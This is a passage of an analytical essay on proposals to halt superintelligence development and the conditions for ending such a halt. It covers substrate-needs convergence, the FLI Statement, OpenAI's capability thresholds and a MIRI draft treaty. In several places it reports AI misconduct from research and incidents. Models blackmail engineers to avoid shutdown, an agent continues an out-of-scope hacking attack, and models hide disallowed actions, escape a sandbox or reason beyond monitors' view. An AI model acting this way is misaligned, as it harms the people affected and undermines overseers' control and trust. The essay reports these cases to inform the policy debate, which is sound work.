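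The scope of the proposal is less clear. A pause in frontier development would stop companies from training any general-purpose model more capable than today's. Later in the interview he asked for a moratorium "specifically" on creating general superintelligence, which might allow several more generations of models. Either way, he would permit narrow systems that cure diseases or do mathematics. He cites restrictions on human cloning and on chemical and biological weapons as precedents. The notes to another 2026 interview, The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, also list the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a model.

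Yampolskiy hasn't said exactly what would count as solving control. In June 2026 he complained that nobody could point to a patent or a paper in *Nature* that explained how to do it, and said he would be very happy if researchers discovered something the following year. Evidence of that kind would fall short of certainty, but a government could lift a moratorium because of it. If the condition were instead the 2022 paper's standard of complete and permanent safety, no evidence could satisfy it, and the ban would stay in place even if somebody had found a design that would never fail.

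## Arguments that one safe system would not be enough

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the LessWrong summary of Yampolskiy's paper, argue that even a superintelligence proven to be safe would eventually become unsafe, because machinery that maintains itself also evolves. Großmann argues that individually safe systems can still do serious harm together. Both arguments imply that certifying a system as safe would not permanently rule out harm, but Ellen wants AI development stopped, while Großmann wants institutions to manage the risk continuously.

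### Machinery that maintains itself

Landry and Ellen call their theory substrate-needs convergence (a substrate is the material something is made of). It concerns machinery that learns from its surroundings and no longer needs people to run it, repair it or replace its parts. Such machinery would need its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories, so it would resemble an automated economy more than a single computer.

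Many writers on AI risk worry that systems with very different goals would all plan to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Landry and Ellen describe a process that requires no planning, in which parts of the machinery keep changing as hardware wears out and software learns. Some changes happen to help a part persist or spread, so that part becomes more common whatever the machinery's goals are. Ellen compares this to feathers, which spread among small dinosaurs although no dinosaur intended to fly.

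The danger comes from the difference between what machines and living things need. Making silicon chips requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and finished chips can work in conditions that people can't survive. Landry and Ellen expect evolving machinery to gradually make the planet more suitable for machines, killing off living things as a side effect. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years, because machines can copy code exactly and produce new hardware within months.

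*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary that Ellen helped to edit, divides the argument into nine steps.

| Step | Claim | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can fully sense, model or act on its surroundings | Argued from noise and the need to simplify |
| 2 | Machinery that modifies itself has effects it can't foresee | Argued on the same grounds |
| 3 | Some of those effects create parts that favour growth more than intended | Argued by analogy with cancer and parasites |
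| 4 | Selection favours those parts | Taken from the general theory of natural selection |
| 5 | Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have | Illustrated but not proved |
| 6 | Growth-favouring parts and goals gradually replace the others | Inferred from the earlier steps |
| 7 | Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs | Mostly assumed, with chip-making as an example |
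| 8 | Machines have a competitive advantage over living things | Assumed |
| 9 | All biological life is eventually destroyed | Conclusion |

### Whether selection must win

Supporters and critics agree that most of the argument depends on step 5. When a reader asked where to find the proof of that step, a supporter answered that people first had to understand the overall argument, which had taken several long calls with the researchers who were willing to try. An unfamiliar proof may need that much explanation, but the answer didn't give people outside those calls a proof they could check.

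The summary illustrates step 5 with two physical systems. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, a tiny measurement error can grow until predictions of their motion are useless. If the effects of a planet-wide machine economy are more like the three bodies than the gas, no controller could predict them for long.

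Ellen also argues that selection can act on every physical effect the machinery has, while a controller can act only on the effects it can detect, model and correct. This is true, but it doesn't establish step 5, because a controller may not need to track every effect. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the air molecules, because it measures the one outcome that matters. Ellen replies that temperature is a misleadingly easy case and that life depends on countless other conditions. That makes control harder, but it doesn't show that no possible controller could manage it.

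A simple population model shows what a proof would have to establish. Suppose that new growth-favouring variants appear u times a year, that each variant makes b copies of itself a year, and that the controller finds and removes each variant at a rate of r a year. The average number of variants, N, then changes at the rate

dN/dt = u + (b − r)N.

If r is greater than b, N settles at u/(r − b). Suppose one new variant appears each year (u = 1), and each variant is copied once a month (b = 12) and removed after a week on average (r = 52). N then averages 1/40, so the machinery has no such variants at least 97% of the time. If removal instead takes two months on average (r = 6), each new variant has a 50% chance of founding a line that grows without limit.

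In this model, step 5 is the claim that r eventually falls below b in every possible system. Selection tends to lower r because the variants that are hardest to detect survive the longest, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But the controller can improve too, so the outcome depends on the rates, and nobody has shown that they must favour the variants.

A reader of the summary similarly objected that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups and leaving a margin for error. Ellen accepts that engineers can correct errors in individual bits and that redundancy works well in aircraft, but points out that an aircraft's software doesn't keep rewriting itself. A machine that learns changes its own code on purpose, so it can't just restore a trusted original whenever something differs. This difference is the best point in favour of step 5. Designers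 might still be able to keep the safeguards fixed while the rest of the machine learns, but nobody knows whether that would work in a system that also rebuilds its own hardware.

One commenter on Ellen's account suggested that a machine civilisation might have an instinct against pollution or a culture that protects life. The commenter compared this to parents teaching small children to use a toilet, and to Hindus in India refraining from eating cows for many centuries although beef is nutritious. Ellen answered that children depend on the adults who teach them, and that cows and people need much the same environment, but self-sufficient machines would have no such reason to look after us.

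The commenter accepted that the evolutionary pressure is real, but not that it must overcome every opposing pressure. A long-run tendency is not a logical necessity, and whether a mind can resist it depends on the mind and its environment. On this reading, which seems fair to the argument as it stands, Landry and Ellen have described a plausible scenario and given reasons to think that building such machinery is unwise.

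Another reader of the summary suggested that a system that cared about people would discover the danger and shut down. A supporter replied that this assumes the system stays aligned long enough and has no goal it values more. But the theory is supposed to apply whatever values the system starts with. An aligned system that understood the theory could also refuse to become self-sufficient in the first place.

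### What Landry and Ellen would prohibit

Ellen concludes that nobody should ever come close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, likewise concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it. Unlike the pause Yampolskiy proposes, this ban would be permanent in the strict sense, because it would stay in place whatever researchers discovered about alignment.

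However, Ellen doesn't think the ban depends on a proof. When the commenter described the problem as unsolvable in practice rather than in logic, Ellen replied that this would also justify doing everything possible to restrict corporate AI development. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* similarly recommends stopping progress towards superintelligence if making it safe is impossible or "unreasonably difficult".

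The theory also covers different systems from most proposed bans. A machine economy that matched ordinary human workers and maintained itself would meet the argument's conditions, but a superintelligence that needed people to make its chips would not, however capable it was. The theory therefore supports a ban on self-sufficient machinery, which governments might enforce by keeping people essential to mining, chip-making and power supply. To extend the ban to all superintelligence, its supporters would have to argue that a superintelligence would soon find a way to do without those people, which is plausible but is a claim about power and planning rather than evolution.

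### Disagreement over values

Großmann makes three claims. The first is that alignment has no well-defined target, because people disagree about what is good, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change. He warns against avoiding this problem by calling a system misaligned whenever its actions turn out badly. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later caused great harm, that would not show that the system had acted against anyone's intentions at the time.

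*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the difficulty. Großmann describes the paper as an application of social-choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences. The field's best-known theorem, by Kenneth Arrow, shows that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. But Eckersley noted that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems, and relied mainly on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about the value of whole populations.

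One of these theorems is easy to illustrate. Imagine a scale of welfare on which 100 is a superb life and anything from 1 to 3 is barely worth living, and compare four worlds:

- World A has a small population at 100.
- World B has the same people at 101, plus a vast crowd at 1.
- World C has as many people as B, all at 2.
- World D has as many people as C, all at 3.

B seems at least as good as A, since the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B if the crowd is large enough, because it is equal and most people gain. D is better than C because everybody gains. Yet many people would judge A at least as good as D, preferring a small number of superb lives to a vast number barely worth living. Together these judgements imply that D is better than itself, so no consistent ranking can include all four.

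Eckersley proposed building uncertainty into a machine's objectives, for example by having it assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 25% or more. In high-stakes uses, a machine could act only when its best option was clearly ahead of the next best, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others. He therefore used the theorem to support design advice, including a larger role for human supervision, and not to argue that supervision must fail.

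Matt Lutz's essay *AI Alignment Is Impossible*, published in the magazine Persuasion in April 2026, belongs with these arguments about alignment. Even if alignment is impossible, control may still be possible, because people with incompatible values can agree that a machine must stop when an authorised operator tells it to. They could still disagree about who the operator should be, even if the machine obeyed.

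Großmann describes one way that changing values could weaken control. People who deal with AI systems every day might gradually accept machines acting more independently. They could then keep the formal power to correct a machine even as it influenced what they wanted to correct.

Others who accept that people's values conflict recommend better procedures. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the failure of universal moral alignment a structural limitation and propose methods that make disagreement visible instead of averaging it away. Großmann finds it more plausible to align AI with the results of a fair process than with a single set of values, but points out that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

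### Safe parts and harmful wholes

Großmann's second claim is that alignment is not solvable even when somebody has specified a target. He cites the complexity results on verification, along with evidence that filters, monitoring and training all leave gaps. For example, he describes a proof that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Useful knowledge can also be hard to separate from dangerous knowledge. For instance, a model that avoids a flawed function while writing secure software may reveal where the flaw is.

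These are good reasons to distrust a guarantee that covers every situation a system might meet. But "not solvable" is too strong, since Großmann himself allows for success in restricted settings. A superintelligence used only in such settings might be controllable, though keeping it there would be a separate problem.

Großmann's third claim is that alignment would not be enough, because aligned systems can form a harmful group. Melo and colleagues' example of an aligned model between two translators showed how this can happen inside one system, but Großmann is more concerned with societies of people and machines. In one experiment he cites, researchers built organisations of several AI agents from models that Anthropic had trained to follow its ethical constitution. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. In another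 experiment, agents with a shared cooperative objective sometimes pursued conflicting goals once they could talk privately.

None of these experiments shows that perfectly aligned agents produce bad groups, because none established that the agents started out perfectly aligned, as Großmann admits. The same is true of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it". This suggests that agents can encourage one another's misconduct, but these agents were already willing to break their limits.

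The claim that one safe system would not be enough follows from what alignment means, so it doesn't really need experiments. Two AI systems that faithfully serve rival governments could fight a terrible war. Each would be aligned with its own operators and might stop the moment they ordered it to. Preventing the war would take an agreement between the governments, because proof that both systems obey would not prevent it.

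Feedback can cause harm without any conflict. Großmann describes a study of software that directs police patrols. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, so the software sends even more officers to the same places, even if they record crime accurately wherever they go. A city can correct this by changing how it uses the data. People would lose control only if the feedback moved too fast for them to correct, or if institutions that depended on the software could no longer switch it off.

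### Continuing management or prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem has been solved. Großmann criticises this for treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all. He regards safety as continuing work, in which developers and institutions should monitor the effects of AI after deployment, hold the people who deploy it responsible, and repeatedly reconsider which uses to restrict. He warns that waiting for a solution "that may never come" could delay measures that people need now.

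This argument works better as an objection to MIRI's exit condition than to a halt. A government could stop frontier development and strengthen its institutions at the same time. If no certificate can ever establish that a superintelligence is safe, somebody could just as easily conclude that the halt should never end. The impossibility of a guarantee doesn't favour either policy by itself, and much depends on whether people could recover from a failure.

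Großmann's policy depends on people being able to recover from failures. If AI agents flood a public agency with submissions, officials and developers can learn from the mistake and change the procedure, but no institution can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He argues that small changes can cross thresholds that are hard to foresee, and he doubts that people can identify catastrophic risks in advance. Those are good reasons to fear that monitoring would give too little warning. He offers no argument that people would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence, so his case for ongoing management is much stronger for today's systems than for superintelligence.

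A ban doesn't need an impossibility proof either. Ellen's co-author von Wendt thinks such a proof would change very little. He compares the situation to a chain reaction that will ignite the atmosphere unless it is contained, and argues that nobody should start it until someone has found a way to contain it, whether or not a way exists. His argument supports a halt until the problem is solved, whereas Ellen's theory, if correct, would require a permanent one.

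Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, likewise calls for a prohibition in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) because no technical solution is in sight. Miotti adds that even if a scientist worked out how to control superintelligence, another company or country could still rush ahead with a version that nobody controlled. A government that lifted its ban after such a discovery would therefore still need the power to stop anyone who ignored the safe design.

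## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its conditions for lifting a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, launched its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known call for a ban that could later be lifted. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. The first is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is strong support from the public.

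Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). So were five Nobel laureates and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 71,000 people have now signed, including 5,000 who signed the same text through the campaign group Ekō.

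The signatories don't all expect the ban to end. Hardin (2026) collected their comments for FLI in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, nobody can ever meet the first condition, so the ban would be permanent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", which would be a reason to keep the ban even after somebody solved the control problem.

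The phrase "not lifted before" makes the statement's two conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but it doesn't require anyone to lift the ban once they are met. A government could keep the prohibition permanently without contradicting the text.

The scope is also a little uncertain. FLI's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release uses "most". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would meet only the press release's definition.

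### A deadline, a consensus and a proof

In March 2023, FLI had instead called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That pause would have stopped frontier development immediately, but it included no safety test, so it could have expired before anyone learned how to control such systems.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 letter but signed the Statement, and he explained the difference in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He reads the Statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, while leaving ordinary AI development alone. He pointed out that the Statement's loudest critics thought superintelligence was years away, so by their own estimate a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect development in the meantime.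 But before each large training run, somebody would have to judge whether it might produce a superintelligence.

PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group, wants a wider ban than the Statement does, with a stricter condition for lifting it. According to its *FAQ*, PauseAI would prohibit general AI systems more powerful than today's "until we know how to build provably safe AI" and have such systems under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. The political half of the condition is stricter than public consent because democratic control has to continue for as long as the systems run, even if the public comes to regret having consented to them.

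### Who would declare a consensus

FLI doesn't say who would decide that scientists agree, which scientists count or how many may dissent. This matters because scientists might agree that a system is controllable when it isn't, or keep disagreeing long after somebody has built a controllable one.

Whether a "broad consensus" exists could depend on which experts are counted. PauseAI quotes surveys in which specialists in AI safety put the chance of a very bad outcome from superintelligence, such as human extinction, at 30% on average. AI researchers in general gave a mean of 14% and a median of 5%, so at least half of them put the risk at 5% or more. If a consensus required nine in ten AI researchers to put the risk below 1%, at least 40% of them would have to change their minds. They might do so quickly if shown a convincing design, since the surveys didn't ask about a particular one. But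 many of the people best qualified to judge such a design work for companies that would profit from a favourable verdict.

The first condition is also demanding because it requires a consensus that superintelligence "will" be developed safely. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former British minister, restated it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as a consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely. One laboratory with a sound method would show that safe development is possible. To believe that it *will* happen, scientists would also have to expect every other laboratory to use the method, which depends partly on how well they think the law would be enforced.

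FLI published a US poll with the Statement. In the poll, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates what the 5% figure shows, because people who reject the status quo or have no opinion may want many different things. The 64% figure is more informative because it suggests that much of the public would wait for scientists to agree, so scientific consensus might secure much of the public buy-in that the Statement also requires.

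One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, and concluded that the Statement was an excuse to stop AI "more or less forever". The reader is roughly right about the history, since nobody waited for a scientific consensus before selling cars. But cars could not have killed everyone, and people could make them safer after seeing the first accidents.

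### Proof or acceptable risk

The sharpest dispute over the Statement was about its conditions for lifting the ban. The policy writer Dean Ball said he would have remained silent if the text had read "we shouldn't do this ever". He was concerned about "until proven safe", his paraphrase of the conditions, because he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, because he had assumed that the drafters included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

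Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Another participant in the debate thought developers could prove safety before building. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited signatory, asked in Hardin's press release for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Almost no proposed proof would meet that requirement taken literally, because a system that can explain chemistry can help a poisoner.

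The outcome under each reading depends on which claim of impossibility turns out to be true.

| What experts must agree on | If no algorithm can judge every program | If nobody can prove any superintelligence safe |
|---|---|---|
| A method that correctly judges every possible system | The ban never lifts | The ban never lifts |
| A proof that one particular design is safe | The ban could lift | The ban never lifts |
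| Strong evidence that one design is acceptably safe | The ban could lift | The ban could lift |

The theorems about arbitrary programs establish only the middle column, and nobody has proposed the condition in the top row. The last column matters more. Independent experts might think a design has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe but be unable to prove it, because no adequate mathematical model of human society exists. The halt could then end under Mowshowitz's reading of the Statement, but it would continue under PauseAI's condition, and would in effect be permanent if such a model is unattainable.

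Under the looser condition, experts could accept bad evidence. If control is impossible, they could judge a superintelligence "acceptably safe" only by mistake. A superintelligence with bad aims might also mislead them on purpose by behaving well until its release. PauseAI's condition protects against this to the extent that the proof's assumptions are true, but it might also block a technology that was safe enough.

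The word "controllably" adds a requirement separate from safety. A benevolent superintelligence that nobody could correct or switch off might be safe, but it wouldn't be controllable. Read literally, the Statement would therefore prohibit such a system even if every scientist agreed that it was benevolent.

### Miotti's case without a proof

Miotti argues for prohibition without relying on any of the theorems. He starts from the fact that engineers train AI systems on enormous amounts of data, then test them and add guardrails without knowing how they work. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Since capabilities are improving much faster than this understanding, he sees no prospect of people learning to control AI in time.

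Miotti argues that controlling superintelligence is impossible in Yudkowsky's weaker sense, that nobody can see a way to do it. A gap in the 2021 theorem would not affect this argument, but his main premise would be false if researchers learned to understand most of what happens inside a model. His reasons therefore support a ban that governments review as the evidence changes, although he doesn't say what evidence would be enough to lift it.

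He thinks a ban is enforceable because few companies can supply what advanced AI needs. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible to satellites. Countries in an agreement could respond to a violator with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

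But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He therefore argues that governments should act quickly, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) he urged them not to wait for another warning shot. The warning also raises a problem for his proposal. If enforcement is getting harder, a ban gives only a limited time to find a solution, unless governments also restrict the chips and research that would make the ban unenforceable.

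### The first condition in late 2026

There is currently no scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. The evidence from the leading companies is mixed, and some of the more worrying evidence comes from their own staff.

Some alignment training carries over to situations unlike those it covered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a failure that Anthropic had found a year earlier, in which models facing fictional dilemmas misbehaved, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. They trained older Claude models to advise people with ethical problems, and the models' misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although advising somebody else is a different task. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the misbehaviour by more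 than a factor of three.

Training models directly on cases resembling the test improved their test scores but not their results on separate audits. This may be the study's most useful finding for anyone writing an exit condition, because developers can train for a test that the condition names in advance.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since the first describes methods that worked in particular experiments and the second describes what often happens. A consensus that developers *will* succeed would have to be based on what usually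 happens.

Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Meanwhile, Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks, but it now puts more of its effort into work that could improve safety within 18 months. That is sensible in the circumstances, but the work is less directly aimed at the kind of understanding that PauseAI's condition requires.

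AI may speed up the research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found fixes for all ten categories of failure it worked on, such as privacy violations, without making the models less capable. But the benchmarks measured known kinds of failure, and the researchers concede that measuring success in alignment is "enormously challenging".

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. The voluntary pause resembles a small conditional moratorium, but its condition is much easier to meet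 than the Statement's, because engineers have a specific breach to repair and the company itself decides when the repair is good enough.

Campaigners doubt that companies will keep policing themselves. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had reached a dangerous level. The report came shortly after OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities.

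In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. It would be strange to announce a scientific consensus on safety while people working on the problem at a leading company still call it unsolved, though one researcher's worry can't show that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

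### Altman and Brockman's smaller conditions

In October 2026, *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) described an emerging push to limit how intelligent AI models may become, which Newton had heard people debate at a conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, joined this push on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin explains that they want AI companies to agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

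In effect this is a series of small moratoria, each with its own exit condition. But the Statement's signatories would prohibit superintelligence until experts are satisfied, whereas Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI and would stop only at agreed levels of capability, some of them beyond human ability.

If control becomes impossible above some level of capability, a sound version of the scheme would stop permanently at the last threshold where anyone could demonstrate adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman accept in principle that this could happen, since they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A series of thresholds also has an advantage over a single one, because each decision concerns a system only somewhat more capable than one people have already studied. The Statement's experts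 might have to judge a superintelligence without having seen anything close to it.

However, each threshold gives reviewers another chance to make a mistake. If there are ten thresholds and reviewers have an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving each, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Reviewers might discover an early mistake in time to correct it, but they might not if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly between two thresholds.

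The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because Altman and Brockman do suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Judging by Lindsey's account of models that reason without writing their reasoning down, that threshold may be close.

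They also suggest a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued a week earlier that companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

A model that gave four successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

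Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first scores 4, the second scores about 5.7. Regulators could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would still have to agree on a text that no company had used in training.

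A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it. He still considers the measure useful, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, it is hard to choose a safe threshold in advance.

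Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own scores, even if nobody could compare them across companies at first. Publishing scores is easier than obeying a limit on them, though. The measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, in which models improve through trial and reward, so companies could respond to a limit by putting more effort into that kind of training.

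## A draft treaty to halt development and how it would end

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition but doesn't explain how governments would run one. A month after its launch, four MIRI researchers published a detailed draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. The researchers expect the halt to last until alignment is solved, possibly for decades, but the articles contain no condition for ending it.

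The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft also restricts the steps towards building one.

### Limits on training

The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model.

| Training run | Rule |
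|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they cap the computation used in training. The cap is slightly below the 2025 frontier. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. The treaty couldn't recall the many that anyone can already download, so it limits retraining instead.

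### Chips and research

Enforcing the cap on training requires knowing where the chips are, so each country would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the cap of 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster could reach the monitored range but would struggle to break the cap.

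A new Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the factory onwards. At declared sites it could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was training a prohibited model. It could also slow the connections between chips, because training requires far more communication between them than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility was doing, its operators would have to switch the chips off.

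The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that spread computation across many sites. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries couldn't fund, publish or teach prohibited research. To check compliance, US and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

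### Inspection and enforcement

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. If it approved an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness when the suspect is a council member. China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory and prevent the council from finding it in violation. But Scher and colleagues don't rely on the council alone. The two countries would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other, and any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could act without the council's permission.

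Such action would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. The draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, subject to review by the council. Members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. It is hard to imagine either superpower keeping that promise if the other bombed one of its data centres, but the threat of strikes might still deter smaller countries.

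### Who could end the halt

Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions might include:

- an alignment field that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
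- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. None of these conditions appears in the draft treaty's articles, so none would be binding.

The technical body could raise the compute limits unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Higher limits would permit larger models but not superintelligence, which Article I prohibits however it is developed. Legalizing it would require an amendment, which the Executive Council could adopt by consensus. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council wouldn't have to follow their advice.

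As written, the draft treaty is a permanent ban that two governments can repeal, although it is intended as a conditional moratorium. Either government could refuse to lift the ban if it thought control was still unsolved. But the two could also agree to lift it without any evidence of safety if both lost patience.

A country could leave the treaty after giving twelve months' notice that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The remaining members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

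Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the main nuclear treaties, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. He recommends limiting an AI agreement to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

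The two plans differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft the halt continues, but under Finke's it expires unless members agree to extend it. If control is impossible, members might never agree on conditions that anyone could meet, and Finke's halt could then expire with the danger unchanged. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

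Finke also gives an example of how an exit test can mislead. Researchers improved an AI system's defences and had well-rewarded testers try to make it produce harmful output in ten test cases. The testers often succeeded in some of the cases, but after 3,000 hours none had succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A government that had used the first test as its exit condition might have lifted its ban before anyone discovered that the defences could be beaten in every case.

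### Why the authors want an end

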